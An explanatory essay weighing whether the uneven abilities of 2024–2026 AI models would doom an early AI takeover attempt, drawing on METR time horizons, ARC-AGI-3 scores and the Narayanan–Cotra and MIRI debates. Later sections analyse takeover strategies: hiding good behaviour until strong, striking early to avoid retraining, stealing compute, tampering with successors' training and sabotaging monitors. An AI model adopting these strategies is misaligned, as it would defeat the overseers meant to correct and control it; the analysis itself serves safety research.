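# Whether the uneven abilities of 2024–2026 AI models would make an early takeover attempt fail

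## What is uneven about AI models of 2024 to 2026

AI models released between 2024 and 2026 far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. They do best at programming, recalling knowledge, and solving problems that give quick feedback on each attempt. They do worse at long stretches of unsupervised work, catching their own mistakes, judgment, and anything that requires a body. Researchers who study how AI systems might seize power disagree about whether these weaknesses would make an early attempt fail, since the systems might find ways around them.

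A takeover attempt is an effort by AI systems to gain power that people cannot take back, against the wishes of those responsible for the systems. This definition excludes a dictator who seizes a country with obedient AI. An early attempt is one by systems that still have serious weaknesses. An attempt by systems better than people at everything relevant would not count as early, whatever the year.

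The discussion mostly concerns agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps towards a goal, with little or no human input. A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program, known as a scaffold or harness, that sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out its reasoning and picks an action, such as running a command or handing a subtask to a second agent. The program carries out the action, adds the outcome to the model's input, and prompts the model again. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe agents of this kind that they built at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read, their scaffold dropped the earliest actions, so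 the agent could no longer see how its work had begun. An agent's performance therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, as do many of the test scores from these years.

### The jagged frontier and how to measure it

The common word for an uneven profile of abilities, "jaggedness", goes back to an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some consultants developed and marketed a new product, which involved 18 subtasks that suited GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it. Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for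 GPT-4, because solving it meant combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. On this case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 71% of those with GPT-4, depending on whether they had received the introduction.

The frontier is called jagged because a model may be able to do one task but not another that seems about equally hard to a person. A person's sense of difficulty is therefore a poor guide to where the model will fail. Many of the professionals in this study gave a wrong answer after following GPT-4, even though they were experienced and working in their own field.

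For some years "jagged" was only a description. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on it. They start from people, since a model only looks jagged beside the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. For each task *i* they take the average μ and the standard deviation σ of a human sample, either ordinary adults or experts, and express the model's score *x* as a distance from that average:

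z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i, cut off at −3 and +3

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

A model that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything has an index of 0. In one worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on a mathematics competition, which puts it in roughly the top 3% of the human contestants, and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, roughly the bottom 16%. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores, here 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an index of 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved more on the visual puzzles, the weaker task, than on mathematics.

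Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to establish how jagged a model is. The index also leaves out information that matters when assessing a dangerous system. It does not show which ability is missing, and because of the cut-off at 3, a model slightly better than the best people looks the same as one that is far better. The full task-by-task profile is more informative than the single number.

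Something close to a full profile exists for two OpenAI models. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They borrow ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing and give each of them 10 points out of 100. Their scores show how things stood in October 2025:

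| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled in two years, but three of the rows did not change. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, meaning that it kept nothing lasting from its own experience and could carry what it worked out in one session into the next only as written text. The retrieval score, which stayed at 4, partly measures the tendency to make up facts. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so it shows where a model falls short of that level but not how far it may exceed people elsewhere. Hendrycks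 and colleagues also deliberately left out physical skills, which makes the models look more capable than they would if those skills were counted.

The tests are narrow because a system can often pass a broad one by using one ability to make up for the lack of another. A low score therefore shows that the model itself lacks the ability, but a system built around that model might still get the job done, for example by using a notebook as its memory.

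### Why training produces uneven abilities

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it knowledge. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, successful attempts earn a reward, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. This takes a huge number of graded attempts, so it works best on fast-feedback tasks, where a computer can do the grading. For example, software can test a program in seconds or check a mathematical answer. In judgment tasks, such as choosing a company's strategy or a direction for research, success is hard to check or slow to appear, so the model gets far fewer graded attempts to learn from.

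According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that reason step by step can automate work in a field if the underlying model already covers the field's knowledge and the field supplies exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Gathering the knowledge and building the checkers costs a lot of money, so the foundation expects abilities to arrive first where the investment pays off. It dislikes the phrase "jagged intelligence" because it thinks the models remain tied to what their developers trained them on and are strongest where that training was concentrated.

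That may be too strong, given the results of the foundation's own test later in the year. But the mechanism explains why programming and mathematics advanced first, and few people dispute that. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that training on checkable rewards may make models more jagged.

The same mechanism also makes it harder to tell whether a gap has closed. Where a computer can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this, deliberate or not, happened with its two earlier sets of visual puzzles. It cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own numbering of colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. The visual score in the Gemini example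 above came from one of those sets, so part of the smoothing there may come from practice on very similar puzzles.

### What agents could do at the start of 2024

In the METR study, Kinniment and colleagues tested how close AI agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which meant making money, buying computing power with it, installing copies of themselves on new machines, and changing course when a plan fails. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included obtaining a student's university login with a fake email (the student had consented, and the testers intercepted the messages) and retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than autonomous replication.

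The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they consistently failed to get past difficulties that arose. They lacked error recovery, the ability to notice that a step has gone wrong and repair it before it ruins the task.

One run of the fake-email task took more than a hundred actions. The agent delegated research on the student without mentioning the university, and the research turned up a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote an email based on the wrong person's interests and started building a fake login page. Each step followed reasonably from the one before, but the mistake at the start spoiled all of them. Testers stepped in when the model refused to continue, because they were measuring its ability rather than its willingness.

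Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. But they wrote that better scaffolds or further training might improve the same models' performance, and that their tests could not rule out that the next generation would succeed. METR has since tracked agents mainly by the length of the tasks they can finish.

### How fast one gap closed

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's third test, began in March 2026 as a demonstration of something that people could do and AI could not. It is a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so what a model has learned from text should be of little use. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games require agents to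 handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt, as real work does.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. If a typical successful person takes *h* actions to finish a level and a model takes *a*, the model earns (h/a)², with a small allowance for beating the human count. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level, and later levels count for more.

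At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. The models left most of the levels unfinished. Slow play, which the squaring penalizes, cannot explain totals this low. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finished scored roughly 4% or more.

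Within six months this had changed, though the widely quoted figures make the change look even more sudden than it was. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories, with features that its developer built for the purpose. News reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside its predecessor's 7.8%, and as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, correcting its own coverage too, those numbers came from different setups. Separating them gives this picture:

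| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the November score of 100%, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

So most of the rise came from better models, and the rest came from giving them memory, which had a large effect. With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best result in the standard one. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored only 13.3% on the public games, but 38.3% once it could keep its earlier reasoning. The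 model had seemed unable to learn new games partly because it could not retain what it had already worked out, and a change to the harness let it do so.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The model wrote compact, almost algebraic notes on each game's rules and planned from those.

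The gap has not closed for every model. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scores 81.7% on the foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, which it treated as noise. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%. The methods are also spreading. The winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which is open source and runs offline, reached 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

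ARC Prize does not regard any of this as AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the world mostly has neither. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, called the model impressive. But he expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. Early experience with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits that expectation. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a newsletter, found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants.

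## The argument that a lopsided system would fail, and the replies

Seizing power is about as open-ended as a task can get, so anyone who doubts that models can handle open-ended work has a ready argument against an early takeover. It has four steps:

1. A takeover needs many different abilities. The system has to break into computers, raise money, keep a secret, persuade or frighten people, run a large organization and eventually control things in the physical world.
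2. A bad enough failure at any one of these ruins the whole attempt.
3. The models of 2024 to 2026 are poor at some of them.
4. So an early attempt fails, probably in public.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which treats the poor ability as a binding weak link, meaning one that makes the whole effort fail however strong the other abilities are. Someone can accept every measurement of jaggedness and still reject the conclusion by denying that the weak abilities are binding. The fourth step also gives some reason for hope, because an attempt that fails in public would be a warning shot, showing the danger before anything irreversible happens and giving people a chance to prepare for stronger systems.

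The argument assumes a system that is trying to take power. Whether any model would try is a separate matter.

### Why the weaknesses might last

Developers find and fix the flaws that affect what they sell. A company with a coding agent hears about broken code within hours, but it gets no feedback on how the same model would manage a secret operation across several countries, and no training data exists for that. Many steps in a takeover are also hard to rehearse. AI mastered the board game Go by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, while driverless cars took far longer than their makers had forecast, partly because data on rare road events is slow to collect. Sceptics expect a takeover to resemble driving more than Go, since chances to observe how a government reacts to discovering a rogue AI are even rarer than those road events.

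Models' lack of practice at conspiracy itself is only limited reassurance, because most of the other abilities a takeover would need have commercial uses. Companies want AI that can plan strategy, negotiate, find security holes and run large organizations, and they train for all of it.

Some sceptics put more weight on long-term planning. Human affairs are hard to predict, and extra intelligence may help less the further ahead one looks. In weather forecasting, a sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks until the seasonal average does just as well. If politics and war are similar, a brilliant ten-year plan is not much better than an ordinary one, and people who use AI for engineering and security could compete with an AI that has long-term plans. Training a model to carry out long plans is also hard. If each step has a 10% chance of leading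 to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps to a reward, and the model learns little from the rest.

But an attacker may not need to see far ahead. Money, computing power and access to other people's systems are useful however events turn out, so a system could gather them without a detailed forecast. It could also choose a plan that takes only weeks. Unpredictability makes elaborate schemes less valuable, but it also limits how far ahead defenders can see.

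Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, debated reliability, among other points, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025. Narayanan describes a "capability-reliability gap", in which a model can do a task but not dependably enough to be left alone with it. The consequences of errors explain much of where agents do and don't work. Tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than agents that shop online, because a report is only text, while a shopping agent takes costly actions in the world. Narayanan had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable, and expected much of the necessary learning to happen slowly, through real work inside organizations. By this reasoning, a takeover attempt is close to the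 worst possible task for an unreliable agent, since errors in few other tasks would have worse consequences.

Cotra thinks the gap comes from one or two missing abilities, chiefly noticing and correcting one's own errors and learning new things without masses of data. If models reached human level at these, they might become reliable in every field at once, without years of practice in each. Companies could develop these abilities by training agents to catch their own mistakes and having them practise in many settings that are cheap to run. For instance, playing ten million rounds of various video games might cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand.

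Narayanan agreed that the gap could close quickly but thought it unlikely. He told Cotra that his thinking would shift if a general-purpose assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could book flights and send emails well enough for him to want to use it. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 gives Cotra's view some support, since the models had to learn each game as they played. But a mistake in these games wastes only a few moves, so the scores are weaker evidence about work where errors have serious consequences.

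### How errors add up over a plan

Suppose a plan has *n* steps. The agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors. If the errors are independent of one another, and any unrepaired error ruins the plan, the chance of success is:

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Small changes in these quantities make a large difference:

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
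| 100 steps at 99% each, no repair | 37% |
| 100 steps at 99% each, 72% of errors repaired | 76% |
| 100 steps at 95% each, 95% of errors repaired | 78% |
| 5 steps at 80% each, repair impossible | 33% |
| The second plan followed by the fourth | 25% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail at a 100-step plan more often than it succeeds. If it catches and fixes 72% of its mistakes, its chance of success doubles. The agent in the third row makes five times as many mistakes but succeeds slightly more often still, because it repairs nearly all of them. Error recovery can therefore matter more than raw accuracy. Poor error recovery also explains why METR's 2023 agents finished so few tasks despite their sensible plans.

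The fourth row, unlike the others, covers mistakes that end the attempt, such as approaching an employee who reports it or launching an open attack that fails. Being able to recover from errors doesn't help at these steps, and even perfect work on every other step can't raise the overall chance of success above 33%. The sceptics' argument therefore depends heavily on how many such steps a takeover contains and whether those steps require abilities that models lack.

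For a fixed plan with a given average accuracy, spreading the accuracy unevenly across the steps always lowers the chance of success. A plan with 95 flawless steps and five at 80% has an average accuracy of 99%, the same as the plan in the first row, but it succeeds 33% of the time instead of 37%. A plan with 99 flawless steps and one impossible step also averages 99%, but it never succeeds. This favours the sceptics only if the plan is fixed, because an agent that chooses its own plan can look for one that avoids its weak abilities.

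Longer plans need much better error recovery. Over 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, an agent that repairs 72% of its errors completes the plan only 6% of the time. It would have to repair about 97% to get back to 76%. These figures, like the half-life model of reliability, assume a constant chance of failure at each step. In practice, one error can affect the steps that follow, as when a GPT-4 agent researched the wrong student and carried that mistake into every later step.

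### Getting round a weak link

Most replies to the sceptics are versions of the idea that a system could route around a weakness. It could reach its goal in a way that doesn't need the weak ability, or it could get that ability from something else, such as copies of itself, tools or people.

A system that can write software but can't operate a robot might attempt a takeover using only software. It could steal computing power, or stay inside the company that built it and tamper with the training of later models. Sceptics answer that this would fall short of a takeover, because copies running on stolen servers do not govern anything, and people can cut the power and fight without computers. Starting an attempt takes much less ability than winning one, so many systems may be able to start one but not win. If only a few methods suit a lopsided system, defenders also have fewer places to watch.

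That answer is sound if the early system has to complete the takeover itself, but weaker if it only needs to survive or hold its position until a later system supplies the missing ability. Such an attempt could look like a failure for months.

Copies of the system can help with the irreversible steps. Suppose three copies vote on each of the five steps in the example, and each copy is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and the chance of getting through all five steps rises from 33% to 58%. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots because they have the same training, and voting can't correct a mistake that all three make. Using different models to check one another would help more, but the system would need models that share its aims or that it can deceive.

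Tools are a more dependable substitute when the missing ability is simple. For example, a harness let models keep their earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, but it is harder to think of a tool that supplies judgment.

People could supply physical labor, legal identities and judgment. But they are also witnesses, and the system often can't repair a mistake it makes with them. Narayanan argues that an AI-run company's success also depends on having an edge over competitors, who have AI as well. A system with excellent business skills gains little if everyone can rent the same skills. Cotra accepts this but warns that if every company has to follow AI advice to keep up, people may remain only formally in charge. The system would then not have to recruit anyone, because people would already have given it authority.

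The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people, replies more broadly in *The Problem* that a superintelligent system could prepare and attempt many takeover routes at once, and only one would need to work. Extra steps make a single plan less likely to succeed, but extra routes make it more likely that at least one does. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. For an early system, though, the routes are unlikely to be independent, because the same weak ability may spoil all of them. And if it tries them one after another, the first visible failure may bring a shutdown, in which case it gets only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success.

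MIRI agrees with the sceptics that weak systems will show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, but it expects strong systems to be well outside the human range. They disagree about how long the mixed period will last. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI's other abilities improve as fast, its weaknesses will not protect anyone for long.

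However, Go and the ARC-AGI-3 games both give fast feedback, so progress on them doesn't show how quickly models will improve at tasks that require judgment. Even if MIRI is right about the pace of improvement, the reply is about later systems. It doesn't address what would happen if a system with today's weaknesses attempted a takeover.

### Whether it would strike too soon

A system aware of its weaknesses could wait. MIRI points out that behaving well until an opportunity arises is such an obvious strategy that even relatively unintelligent people can manage it. If lopsided systems do this, the fourth step of the sceptics' argument may be false even if the first three are true. There would be no early attempt to serve as a warning shot, and the first attempt would come from a system that no longer had those weaknesses.

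A model waiting for the right moment to attempt a takeover has to estimate its own chances against all of humanity, a judgment on which it gets almost no feedback. It could be superb at breaking into computers and poor at making this estimate. If several systems are waiting, the first attempt comes from the most overconfident one, even if their estimates are right on average.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose an attempt needs 24 months of preparation. Each system makes its own estimate, the estimates centre on the right answer with a standard deviation of six months, and each system strikes when its estimate tells it to. On average, the first attack then comes at the following times:

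| Systems making independent estimates | Average time of first attack |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19 months |
| 10 | 15 months |
| 1,000 | between 4 and 5 months |

With a thousand systems, one attacks far too early. But copies of one model do not make independent estimates, and only a few companies train the strongest models, so the upper rows are probably closer to reality. A safety margin also delays the first attack. If each of ten systems adds a year to its estimate, the first attack comes after about 27 months, by which time the preparation is sufficient. With a thousand systems, the same margin still leaves the first attack more than seven months early.

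Rapid progress makes a useful warning shot less likely. When new models need much less preparation than old ones, a capable later model can be ready before an overconfident early system attempts a takeover.

A system with good judgment could also make a premature attempt. Developers often retrain and replace their models, and a system may expect to lose its goals in the process. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but has only a 5% chance of lasting that long with its goals intact. Waiting then gives it a 3% chance of winning, so a system that cared only about winning would act now. The calculation changes if it expects its successors to share its goals, or if it has something to gain from cooperating with people. A first attempt could therefore come from an overconfident system or from one that expects its chances to get worse, and it would probably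 fail in either case.

It is less clear that people would learn the right lesson from the failure. Narayanan is optimistic that they would, and his reason doesn't depend on the models' weaknesses. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and says "Safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult." He thinks that if weak models get loose first, society can build up defenses before strong ones arrive. He expects progress to be continuous enough to give warning, provided that researchers measure the right things. Cotra doubts both the defenses and the warning. AI systems that share an interest in escaping control might work together, so defenders could not count on some to restrain others. Companies might also use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that outsiders see little until the systems are very strong.

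MIRI is more pessimistic still. The first AIs to show a dangerous behaviour, such as plotting to deceive their testers, tend to be bad at it, so some observers conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Developers who train against the visible signs may only hide the behaviour. Even clear proof that one project is dangerous does not stop less cautious projects.

People might also not recognize a failed attempt. They could mistake an AI agent's theft for ordinary crime, or its clumsy attempt to copy itself for a software fault. The more lopsided the system, the more its failure may look like incompetence, and the easier it becomes to fix the particular fault and carry on.

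### An attempt to put numbers on it

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, have tried to measure how close present models come to the conditions for losing control of them. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, score each model on three factors:

- **Motive (M)** covers tendencies that conflict with what people want, including self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and flattery.
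- **Capability (C)** covers working without supervision, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Evasion (E)** covers awareness of being in a test or under watch, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage of controls.

They used 29 sets of test tasks and multiplied the results:

Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Because the three factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them pulls down the whole score, and a zero makes it zero. A model with 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12, and halving any one of the three would halve the total. The 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and they are useful mainly for comparing models.

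To check whether the score predicts anything, the team built 20 simulated scenarios, each in 20 versions. In one, an agent short of memory could kill another agent's process and describe this as routine maintenance. GPT-4.1, an older model, read the record of each finished run, and a run counted as a failure of control only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and GPT-4.1 missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models in individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting what a particular model will do in a particular situation.

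The models' abilities were uneven, averaging 0.71 for awareness of their situation but only 0.18 for hiding their abilities and 0.21 for sabotage. Most could tell that someone was monitoring them but did little about it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro evaded monitoring more and produced more failures. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, knew about as much as the others about dangerous weapons but was weaker at carrying out a plan, doing much worse at hacking and at working unsupervised.

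Huang and colleagues also found that the factors can rise together. When they switched on step-by-step reasoning in three Qwen models, the motive scores rose by 18% to 33% and the models generally became more capable, especially at unsupervised work. But defenders gain from lowering any one factor. For one Qwen model, extra training against its worst motives, combined with a monitor given a description of how the model tended to deceive, cut the failure rate from 32% to 22%.

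The method applies the weak-link idea between its three factors but averages the separate abilities within each one, which is where the idea matters most to the sceptics' argument. A model with expert knowledge of weapons and no ability to work alone therefore gets a middling capability score, although it could not carry out an attack by itself. The score also doesn't measure physical work, long-term strategy or error recovery as separate abilities.

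The simulations also have limits. In at least one scenario, the agent was instructed to hide a copy of a hacking tool, so a failure there partly shows obedience. The scenarios test only parts of a takeover attempt, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are now well behind the strongest models. The scores are reasonable for comparing older models, but they can't show whether a missing ability would make a takeover attempt fail.

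### Three questions to ask of each case

Nobody has observed an AI system trying to take power, so the evidence has to come from smaller efforts that require some of the same abilities. How relevant each effort is to the weak-link argument depends on three questions.

1. **Which weak ability was in play?** An agent can fail because it lost track of its work, misjudged a person or had no hands. It can also fail because a safeguard blocked it or because it declined to continue, and failures of that kind say nothing about a missing ability.
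2. **Did the weakness stop the effort, or only slow it?** A binding weak link leaves the goal out of reach however often the agent tries. If the agent gets there after ten times as many attempts, the weakness cost it time and money. That still matters where defenders are watching, because delay gives them longer to notice.
3. **What made up for it?** More attempts, extra copies, a better harness or a human helper may have supplied what the model lacked. A system acting against its developers' wishes could make copies of itself if it had the computing power. It could not count on an engineer to rescue it when it got stuck.

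## How fast the length of tasks that models can finish is growing

Researchers have measured long unsupervised work more carefully than most of the other AI weaknesses that sceptics cite. METR measures it by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The best models' horizon grew from about an hour in early 2025 to about a working week in late 2026.

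### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but no prior context for the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

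An AI agent then tries each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* by solving the same equation for time:

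t_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR therefore calculates every horizon it reports for a model from a curve defined by two numbers. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so any error in the curve's shape affects both.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. A model also does not have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed group. On the tasks it always failed, six attempts were no better than one, so a missing ability seems to have been the limit there, at least for that model in that harness.

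### The figures from 2025 and 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which covered models going back to 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Growth was already faster among models released from 2024 onwards, and later estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
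|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the 2025 paper, discusses the figure for Opus 4.5. The last row comes from METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). By then METR had built a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended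 ones, and that models still fell short of people where the work needed judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gives the figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The table is roughly consistent with that doubling time. The length rose from about 5 hours to about 40 in ten months, which is three doublings. The comparison is loose because the 5-hour figure comes from the old tasks and the 40-hour figure from the new ones.

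A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, which would take almost two years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. If the faster rate held, the best models would have a horizon of about ten working weeks by September 2027 and about two working years by September 2028.

### What happens at higher success rates

A 50% success rate is good enough when failures do little harm. A mathematician, for example, can throw away nine bad proofs and keep the tenth. But some steps in a takeover attempt allow no second try, and five such steps with an 80% chance of success each would all succeed only 33% of the time. So for a takeover attempt, the length of task that a system can complete almost every time matters more than the length it can complete half the time.

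METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Success then decays with length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

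P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If a model's chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by the model's 50% horizon, *h*, it has a 25% chance on a task of length 2*h* and a 12.5% chance on one of length 3*h*. This pattern is plausible if a long task is a chain of steps and one unrepaired mistake at any step ruins it. It also needs only one number per model, and it fitted the 2025 data well. Under this pattern, the horizon for a success rate *p* is *h* · log₂(1/*p*), so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

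The half-life model no longer fits. The 80% horizon is a seventh of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.2, an eighth for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a tenth for Opus 4.6. The half-life model would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's curve gives 1 hour 10 minutes. The table below applies both the half-life model and METR's curve to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the point above which METR considered its old tasks unreliable. The last column assumes that success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6.

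| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve, slope of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours | about 1½ hours |
| 90% | about 2½ hours | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 26 seconds |

The 26-second figure is too uncertain to take literally, because it comes from the far end of a curve that METR fitted mainly to the middle of the range. Still, the difference between the columns shows that we can infer little about near-perfect reliability from a 50% horizon.

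The fit is probably poor because tasks of equal length vary greatly in how hard they are for a model. A model then fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, which flattens the curve and would explain GPT-5's split into thirds. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found further evidence against a constant failure rate. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model with a half-life of one hour, Ord's formula predicts that success falls from 98% at 2 minutes to 71% at 30, but Fithian found almost no drop over that range.

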